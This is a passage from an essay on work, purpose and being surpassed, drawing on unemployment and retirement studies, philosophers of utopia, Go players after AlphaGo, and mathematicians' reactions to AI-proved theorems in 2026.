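The job was to walk around the block four times a day and record what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all. The well-being index combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability and people's sense of control and stability. Depression was 0.24 standard deviations less severe in the work group than in the control group. For comparison, refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar began the study 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not.

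The workers seemed to know that the job was good for them. When the eight weeks were over, Hussam and colleagues offered them another week of work, and about two-thirds were willing to do it without pay. More than half of all the workers chose unpaid work over being paid 200 taka (about $2.50) to answer a short survey, even though the typical refugee had no savings.

Hussam and colleagues looked for the reason. Workers did not spend their days very differently from people who got only cash, and giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference. The clearest effect was on how valuable people felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they had work and lower when they had only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Much of the men's gain may therefore have been a feeling that they mattered at home because they were useful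 elsewhere.

The job was designed for the experiment, and the camps would have carried on without it. But the researchers told the workers that better information would help aid organisations provide services. The experiment therefore shows that people can benefit from work they believe is useful, but not whether they would benefit from work they knew was unnecessary.

A programme in Marienthal itself comes closer to testing that. From 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that now includes the village. Most worked on local projects for a social enterprise, in jobs they presumably knew had been created to suit them. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, compared people who had started work with those still waiting to start. The workers had more structure, company, purpose and recognition,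 and most of the gains lasted into later years. But they also had more money, and the first cohort had only 62 people.

Both experiments studied people who had been without work while others had it. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) suggests that guaranteed jobs may help the long-term unemployed more than a basic income would, while the wider population may benefit more from the security and freedom of cash. If so, these experiments overstate what most people would lose by not working.

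### People who live well without jobs

Retirement shows that people can be content when they are no longer needed at work. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70% felt much the same afterwards, 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and 5% felt steadily better. None of the groups it identified had a lasting decline, but the study covered only people who lived for at least eight years after retiring.

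This is hard to explain if people need everything on Jahoda's list. Retirees have less purpose than employed people, about as little as the unemployed, and they have even less company and activity than the unemployed do. But they have almost as much status as people with jobs, and they usually have enough money. Perhaps unemployment hurts mainly because it makes people poor and ashamed, and being useless in itself hurts much less.

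The best evidence that unemployment hurts partly because people are expected to work comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose when they officially became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They were no more useful than before, but nobody now expected them to have a job. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, others in their household or many people in their region are out of work too. If machines did everyone's job, people might not feel ashamed of being out of work.

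Marienthal is a warning against assuming that unemployment does less harm when everyone shares it. Nearly everyone there lost their work together, and community life still broke down. But the village was also desperately poor. Nobody has yet studied a whole society that was comfortable and had chosen to be permanently idle.

Choice seems to matter a lot. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out, and they do worse than those who wanted to retire. Mothers who stay at home are also happier if they want to be there. People who lost their work to a superintelligence would have no more choice than the villagers of Marienthal had.

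Retirees can also look back on having been needed, and many people regard a pension as a reward for that. Students get, on average, only slightly less of what is on Jahoda's list than workers do, and they can look forward to being needed later. A generation that machines had made redundant from birth could do neither, and no existing group shows how its members would feel at forty.

### Danaher's case for giving up work

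The philosopher John Danaher thinks we should want machines to take our jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that paid work is bad for most people, even if they don't always realise it. Employers control much of what workers do and say, jobs are becoming less secure, pay is very unequal, and work takes up people's free time. Few people can escape these problems by changing jobs, because they are found across the whole labour market.

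Danaher also thinks that automation threatens more than jobs, because if machines make the discoveries and solve the social problems, people lose the connection between their efforts and what happens in the world. People could try to keep that connection by merging with machines. He prefers to let the machines do this work while people withdraw to games, friendships and imagined worlds where their own choices still make a difference.

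But most of Danaher's complaints are about having to work for a living, which isn't the same as being needed. Volunteer lifeboat crews are unpaid and can leave when they like, but people drown if nobody turns out. His case against jobs gives the crews no reason to welcome a robot lifeboat, though people who need rescuing would have a very good one. Lottery winners seem to want something between his position and ordinary employment. In several American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of them kept working, and many of the Swedes took longer holidays or shorter hours, which let them escape the worst of work and still be useful.

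Withdrawal would also leave people with little power over whoever ran the machines (see "How esteem and power depend on intellect in practice"). Even if they kept power, they would still have to find the games worth playing.

### Suits on games in utopia

Bernard Suits defended a life of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper from Aesop's fable. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but won't carry it there by hand. The rules forbid the easiest method, and players accept them because they make the game possible.

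Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines instantly supply anything people want, and nobody is ill or unhappy. There would be no point in farming, medicine or charity. People who loved building houses could still build them by hand, and scientists could still work out answers that were already in the computer, much as people solve a crossword without looking at the solution, but both would be playing games. Since nobody would have to do anything, Suits concluded that games would be what made life there worth living.

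The strongest objection to Suits's utopia comes from his own hero, the Grasshopper. He has a vision in which the builders and scientists decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that old scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they convince everyone else, and utopia ends.

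That may be too gloomy. Mountaineers know that nobody needs them on the summit, and some give up almost everything to get there. But most also have families, employers or students who need them when they come down, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that games could fill a whole life. Mathematicians and professional Go players have begun to find out how it feels when something they did for its results becomes more like a game (see "How people have reacted to being surpassed").

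### Bostrom on purposes made to order

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that superintelligence has arrived and everything has gone well. He calls the loss of our jobs shallow redundancy. Under deep redundancy, there would also be a shortcut to any result we pursue in our free time. You might plan to exercise, but a pill could make you just as fit. You might want to bring up your children, but a robot might do it better.

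He doesn't think this would make life bad. People could still have great pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also create artificial purposes by adopting goals that rule out shortcuts, such as winning a tournament through their own practice. If they didn't care enough about the goal, technology could make them care. Some purposes might survive without anyone inventing them, such as keeping up a tradition or honouring the dead.

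If you adopt a purpose merely to have one, you can drop it just as easily. If you take up the cello because you need a goal, and practising becomes tedious, an easier instrument would meet that need equally well. A parent with a hungry baby can't switch goals this way, because the baby still needs to be fed. Altering your brain would make the goal harder to drop, but it wouldn't make it more worthwhile. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. If you rewired yourself to share his passion, you might be perfectly content, but there would still be no need to count the grass.

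Other people can give you a purpose that is harder to drop. If your friend Ana wants you to cook her birthday dinner yourself, a better meal from a machine won't do. She needs you in the full sense, since there is no substitute, and she needs you because you already matter to her. It would be different if she asked only to give you something to do, because then you would both be pretending for your benefit.

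This would do little for someone who had no Ana. Today a lonely person with an ordinary job has colleagues who depend on them a little and notice when they don't turn up, and some of those colleagues may become friends. If nobody needed strangers for anything, lonely people would lose one of the main ways they come to matter to anyone.

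## How people have reacted to being surpassed

### A forecast from 1960

In December 1960, a team at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, sent NASA a report on how space exploration might affect human affairs. Donald N. Michael led the team, according to Brookings' *Communications technology and extraterrestrial life*. In an endnote about life on other planets, the team mentioned speculation that scientists and engineers "might be the most devastated" of all groups if people discovered superior creatures.

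The team reasoned that these professions are about mastering nature, which is the same for every species. A superior species might have physics that made all human theories obsolete, and people might lack the culture or even the brain to learn it. But people would still have their own hopes, motives and history to write about, so historians and novelists had less to fear.

People still cite this forecast, though it had almost no evidence behind it. The endnote doesn't name anyone who had done the speculating, and the closest evidence was a questionnaire for readers of the *Saturday Review*, an American magazine. Readers answered many other speculative questions in detail, but most left the one about superior life blank. The team suggested that the idea was too foreign to them or that it made them anxious, but a blank answer is consistent with either explanation.

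The forecast also assumed that the superior minds would be unfamiliar with human culture, but AI systems learned from human writing. Writers were among the first people to organise against them. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit how studios could use AI.

Michael's team wanted researchers to study what had happened when less technologically advanced societies met more advanced ones, and wrote that "some thrived, some endured, and some died". One well-known account of a dying society had already blamed its decline on a loss of purpose.

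### Rivers in Melanesia

W. H. R. Rivers, a British doctor and anthropologist, visited the islands of Melanesia in the south-west Pacific in 1908 and 1914 and found that their people were disappearing. On Motalava, for example, the population fell from 697 to 568 in about three years. Colonial magistrates and missionaries had banned many local customs. When they stopped head-hunting in the Solomon Islands, they didn't realise how much of the islanders' religious and ceremonial life depended on it.

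Rivers (1922) argued in *The Psychological Factor* that these bans had taken away nearly everything that made life interesting, and that this loss might be the most powerful cause of the decline. He knew that Europeans had brought measles, dysentery and other diseases, as well as alcohol and guns, but he called the new diseases and poisons "only the immediate causes of mortality". He thought they killed so many people because the islanders no longer wanted to live.

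Rivers had three kinds of evidence. Long-term residents told him about islanders who seemed healthy and then died after a day or two of some trivial illness. He also believed that people could die within days of learning that an enemy had put a spell on them. Finally, he compared islands and found that populations were holding up where people had kept Europeans out and where they had enthusiastically taken up Christianity, which he thought had given them a new interest in life.

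The comparison is the best of the three, but it doesn't separate the effects of purpose from those of disease. Islanders who kept Europeans out also kept out many of the infections Europeans carried. The Christian populations had grown "after an initial drop", which could mean that an epidemic had killed the most vulnerable people and left the survivors with some immunity.

Samoa, in Polynesia, provides a much clearer comparison. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, and more than a fifth of the population died. The governor of American Samoa, on neighbouring islands, imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. The two populations shared a language and most customs, and both lived under foreign rule, so a difference in their will to live is very unlikely to explain the difference in deaths.

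Historians now generally attribute the population decline in Melanesia to introduced diseases, including sexually transmitted infections that made people infertile, and to colonial violence and the recruitment of islanders for plantation work. Some of this was already known in 1922. Rivers's essay appeared in *Essays on the Depopulation of Melanesia*, which has a separate chapter on disease, and Rivers quotes a missionary who blamed the plantations for the losses on Motalava and nearby islands.

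Rivers may have been generalising from his work in the First World War, when he treated soldiers for shell shock. The University of Cambridge's *Rivers beyond Regeneration* describes Tim Bayliss-Smith's suggestion that Rivers came to think whole societies could suffer something similar. Islanders may well have felt that way, even if it wasn't what killed most of them. But they had been conquered, not shown a superior intellect, and they could have learned that Europeans had better ships without losing their ceremonies.

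### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players are a better test, because they lost only their place at the top when a machine surpassed them. In March 2016 Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a play that, by its own estimate, a human player had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing. Lee won the fourth game with a move about as unlikely.

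The Go player Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying Go. AI may not have been the whole reason he retired, since he had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association over its fees, and top players usually peak well before 36. Ke Jie of China, who was ranked first in the world when he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, kept playing and won more international titles.

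The Go professionals who kept playing after AlphaGo's victory got better. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo won. Players also made more moves that no professional had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves were better than earlier new moves had been.

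Some of this was probably copying. In a separate study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the largest improvements in the early part of the game, where players can memorise a program's recommendations, and among younger players. A move that is new among human players may have come from a program, so we can't tell from the rise in novelty how much people invented for themselves.

It also doesn't show how they felt. Lee complained that he could never be the best, which would have been just as true if he had been playing better than ever. Others evidently cared less about being surpassed than about improving or beating other people. Beating other people is also how chess champions have kept their fans ("How esteem and power depend on intellect in practice").

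The mathematician Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. But unlike Go players, mathematicians can't keep machines out of the contest.

### Tao's address and the August results

On 24 July 2026, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, addressed the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, the field's largest meeting. A few days earlier, Claude had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough to post on social media. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports that Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and that many people in the audience felt completely lost. Tao advised them to step back and ask why they did mathematics. Andrew Sutherland told Howlett at the congress that mathematicians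 might be "the canary in the coal mine for a lot of other professions".

A week later OpenAI announced ten more results from its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on the main result in any of these problems for at least a decade. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reports that the company put the cost of solving them at around $2,000.

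Some mathematicians were angrier about OpenAI's announcement than about the mathematics. People can accept that a machine has surpassed them and still object when its owner says they were making no progress. One of the key steps combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The mathematician Fournier-Facio said those papers showed that people had not been stuck on the problem. He accepted that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, but the press release seemed to ignore the earlier work.

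### The Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. A week later, Aaronson wrote that people were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main theorem-provers. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. His 13-year-old daughter joked that she had maybe two more weeks to become a mathematician, and he had no idea what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

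Two days after the announcement, about 150 students, postdocs and professors gathered at the University of California, Berkeley, to hear Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up called Axiom Math. Jordana Cepelewicz, who was there, describes the event in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Ono told the students that the profession they were training for might not exist when they graduated. "You need to brace," he said. They interrupted every slide with questions, and one told him, "I'm not entirely sure what our takeaway is supposed to be."

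That was a reasonable thing to ask. Aaronson has a secure job and has proved many theorems, so if he is surpassed, he loses a role he has already enjoyed, while the students were still years away from theirs. They were also hearing the bad news from someone whose company hoped to profit from it, so it's hard to say how much of their anger was about being surpassed and how much was about who was telling them.

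### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers at once. Reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives 719, presumably because OpenAI had by then removed three over a sign error. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts the 372 problems instead. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of them, about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made some progress on roughly one in eleven.

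*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the website Proofs and Prompts, collects more than a hundred short responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote "I am stunned" after recognising a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The trick, which he had used in a recent paper, replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics.

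Sauer's defeat was odd because the machine had got more use out of his idea than he had. He had contributed to its success, but nobody had needed to ask him for the idea.

*OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that some researchers complained on social media after OpenAI beat them to results they had been working on. Alvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut asked why the company had to release hundreds of solutions at once. Alpöge acknowledged that some people might have to abandon projects but called it a momentous day for mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported publishing quickly so that people would not waste time on theorems a machine had already proved.

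Buzzard is right if the point of the work is to find out whether the theorem is true. But a doctoral student three years into a project was also counting on it for a degree and a first job, and learning of the proof earlier only reduces the wasted effort. Howlett notes that a few months before the congress, any one of the summer's big results could have won a young mathematician a prominent publication and a coveted permanent post.

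### The Riemann proof

On 19 November somebody at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis. He told them not to be sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to the news that Alpöge and Claude had proved it. Forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. Even people who had spent the year watching AI solve famous problems had little time to get used to the idea.

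The Association for Human Mathematics responded the same day. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. Lean's community answered the objection about correctness by certifying the proof the next day. The objection about understanding was harder to answer, and days later Buzzard still said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

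Most of the statement is about power. The association accused AI companies of using famous problems to publicize the superintelligence they want to build, and called for democratic oversight of those companies. Its members might have reacted differently if a public university had owned the machine.

This makes it hard to say whether the Brookings team's forecast came true. Many mathematicians were distressed, as the team predicted, but they were reacting all at once to a superior mathematician, rival companies with enormous budgets, quarrels over credit and the possible loss of their careers. An alien that answered questions politely and wanted nothing in return might have upset them much less.

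### Mathematicians who were hopeful or unmoved

Some mathematicians expect to do more with AI than without it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes a researcher named Saha, who thinks those who adapt early will "find boundless possibilities". Saha compares the sceptics to John Henry, the American folk hero who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill. Trefor Bazett, another mathematician, thinks human ingenuity and AI together could bring about a golden age.

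That depends on people continuing to add something. Saha and Bazett commented in August, when it was easier to think of AI as a productivity tool. In chess, people and programs did well together for a period, and the October release suggests that the equivalent period in mathematics could be short.

Orr Shalit of the Technion in Israel was unmoved for a different reason. In *What's not new*, Shalit (2026) writes that he is tempted to ask colleagues who are having an existential crisis why they waited so long, since he had his "*decades* ago". He points out that hardly anybody has cared about a typical pure mathematician's work, and that even some of the most celebrated results matter only to a handful of other mathematicians. A mathematician who has already accepted this has less to lose when a machine proves the theorem first.

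Shalit wrote this before the Navier–Stokes announcement, but his argument doesn't depend on how good the machines are. It does leave out the few people who value a mathematician's work. The mathematician may care a great deal about them, and they are the people who could now ask a machine instead.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede offer another kind of reassurance in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, the machines had not proved these theorems, and mathematics was not under threat. But a computer had checked every step of the 17-million-line argument, so the theorem was true whether or not people called it a proof. The definition also protects mathematicians only until machines learn to explain their proofs well. Braverman's argument that people decide what matters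 to them is safer, because better explanations wouldn't refute it ("Contributions that do not depend on being cleverer").

These views come from people who chose to write about the subject, and most of those whose jobs are known are established academics. Proofs and Prompts asked its contributors to sign with only their names, without affiliation or seniority, to show that they all shared the same situation. As a result, readers can't tell whether students and professors felt differently. Research mathematicians are also a small group, and those with permanent posts were still paid after the machines overtook them. A translator or an accountant in the same position might lose income as well as pride, which unemployment research suggests is much worse ("Whether it is bad not to be needed").

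These reactions are also very early. By the start of December the Navier–Stokes result was three months old and the Riemann proof two weeks old. Lee Sedol, by comparison, retired more than three and a half years after losing to AlphaGo.

### What the profession did

Mathematicians organised quickly, and some had signed a Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics by the time of the August results, when OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people with such concerns. Before its October release, OpenAI also consulted mathematicians in the Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI (AGMAI). According to 王, AGMAI recommended publishing without waiting for people to check the results or even understand them all. It also warned that companies with private models could get ahead of everyone else and cut most mathematicians off from their own subject.

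OpenAI said it had followed the advice on publication. The advisers replied that the mathematical community would judge how far the company had followed their recommendations. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI maths release*, they call the publication "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. Mathematicians had some influence, but it was limited. OpenAI asked for their opinion when it could have ignored them, but it alone decided what to build and when to release it.

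Other proposals would change what mathematicians reward. In the text of his Philadelphia lecture, quoted by McBurnett, Tao wants less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on what he calls digestion, which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. He thinks the most valuable part is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". In an interview called "No More Heroes", he acknowledged that "some things are being lost", such as the romance of Andrew Wiles working alone in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem.

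Qi Guo of Renmin University of China made a stricter proposal in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). Guo suggests judging a paper only by what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or creating a new concept. The author would get no credit for work those tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand.

Crediting people only for work that AI could not reproduce is a fair way to measure their contribution today, but it would be hard to build a career on such a system. Suppose AI could reproduce 60% of a thesis when a student starts it and 90% when she hands it in. The thesis would have earned 40% of full credit at the start but earns 10% at the end, although she did everything she had planned. Students could not know in advance how much of their work would count.

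Nobody yet knows how all this has affected the number of mathematicians. American universities take most applications for doctoral programmes in December and January, so the first students to choose or avoid mathematics since the Navier–Stokes result are only now applying. Hiring committees are also partway through their year. Enrolment in 2027 will be better evidence than any statement, because it will also reflect the decisions of people who chose something else without saying so.

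### Experiments and polls on the wider public

In a 2023 study, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin had some participants read about advances in AI and others read about trees, then asked them all how essential various traits were to being human. Those who had read about AI put more weight on traits that machines seemed to lack, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect.

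De Toffoli and Duede's definition of proof fits the same pattern, and so does some of the enthusiasm for digestion. They may still be right. If machines take over one part of an activity, it makes sense to ask what else people valued in it. But people would probably produce such definitions whether or not they were true, which is a reason for caution.

Being replaced by a machine may also hurt less than being replaced by a person. Armin Granulo and colleagues found in 2019 that people would rather see other workers replaced by people than by robots, but would rather lose their own jobs to robots. Losing to a robot seemed less of a threat to their self-worth, perhaps because nobody expects to calculate as fast as a computer. Participants were mostly imagining the loss, though, and a mathematician who had spent twenty years on a problem might not find it so comforting to lose to a machine.

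A common rival might bring people closer together. In 2020 Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found that reminding people about robot workers made them less prejudiced against other human groups. But that year Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz also found that people who worried more about automation tended to be more hostile to immigrants. Thinking about robots in general may make all humans seem alike, while fearing for your own job may make other applicants seem like a threat.

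Polls measure worry about jobs better than they measure any feeling of being surpassed. Gallup found that 22% of American workers in 2023 worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up from 15% two years earlier. Nearly all of the increase came from college graduates, among whom it rose from 8% to 20%. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2025 that 52% of workers were worried about the future use of AI at work and 32% expected it to leave them with fewer opportunities.

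Those answers predate the proofs of 2026, and a person can fear for a job without feeling inferior to whatever takes it. A later Pew survey, from June 2025, addresses the question more directly. It found that 53% of American adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% thought it would make them better. Half thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% thought it would make them better. Relationships were among the traits that Santoro and Monin's participants emphasized when they read about AI.
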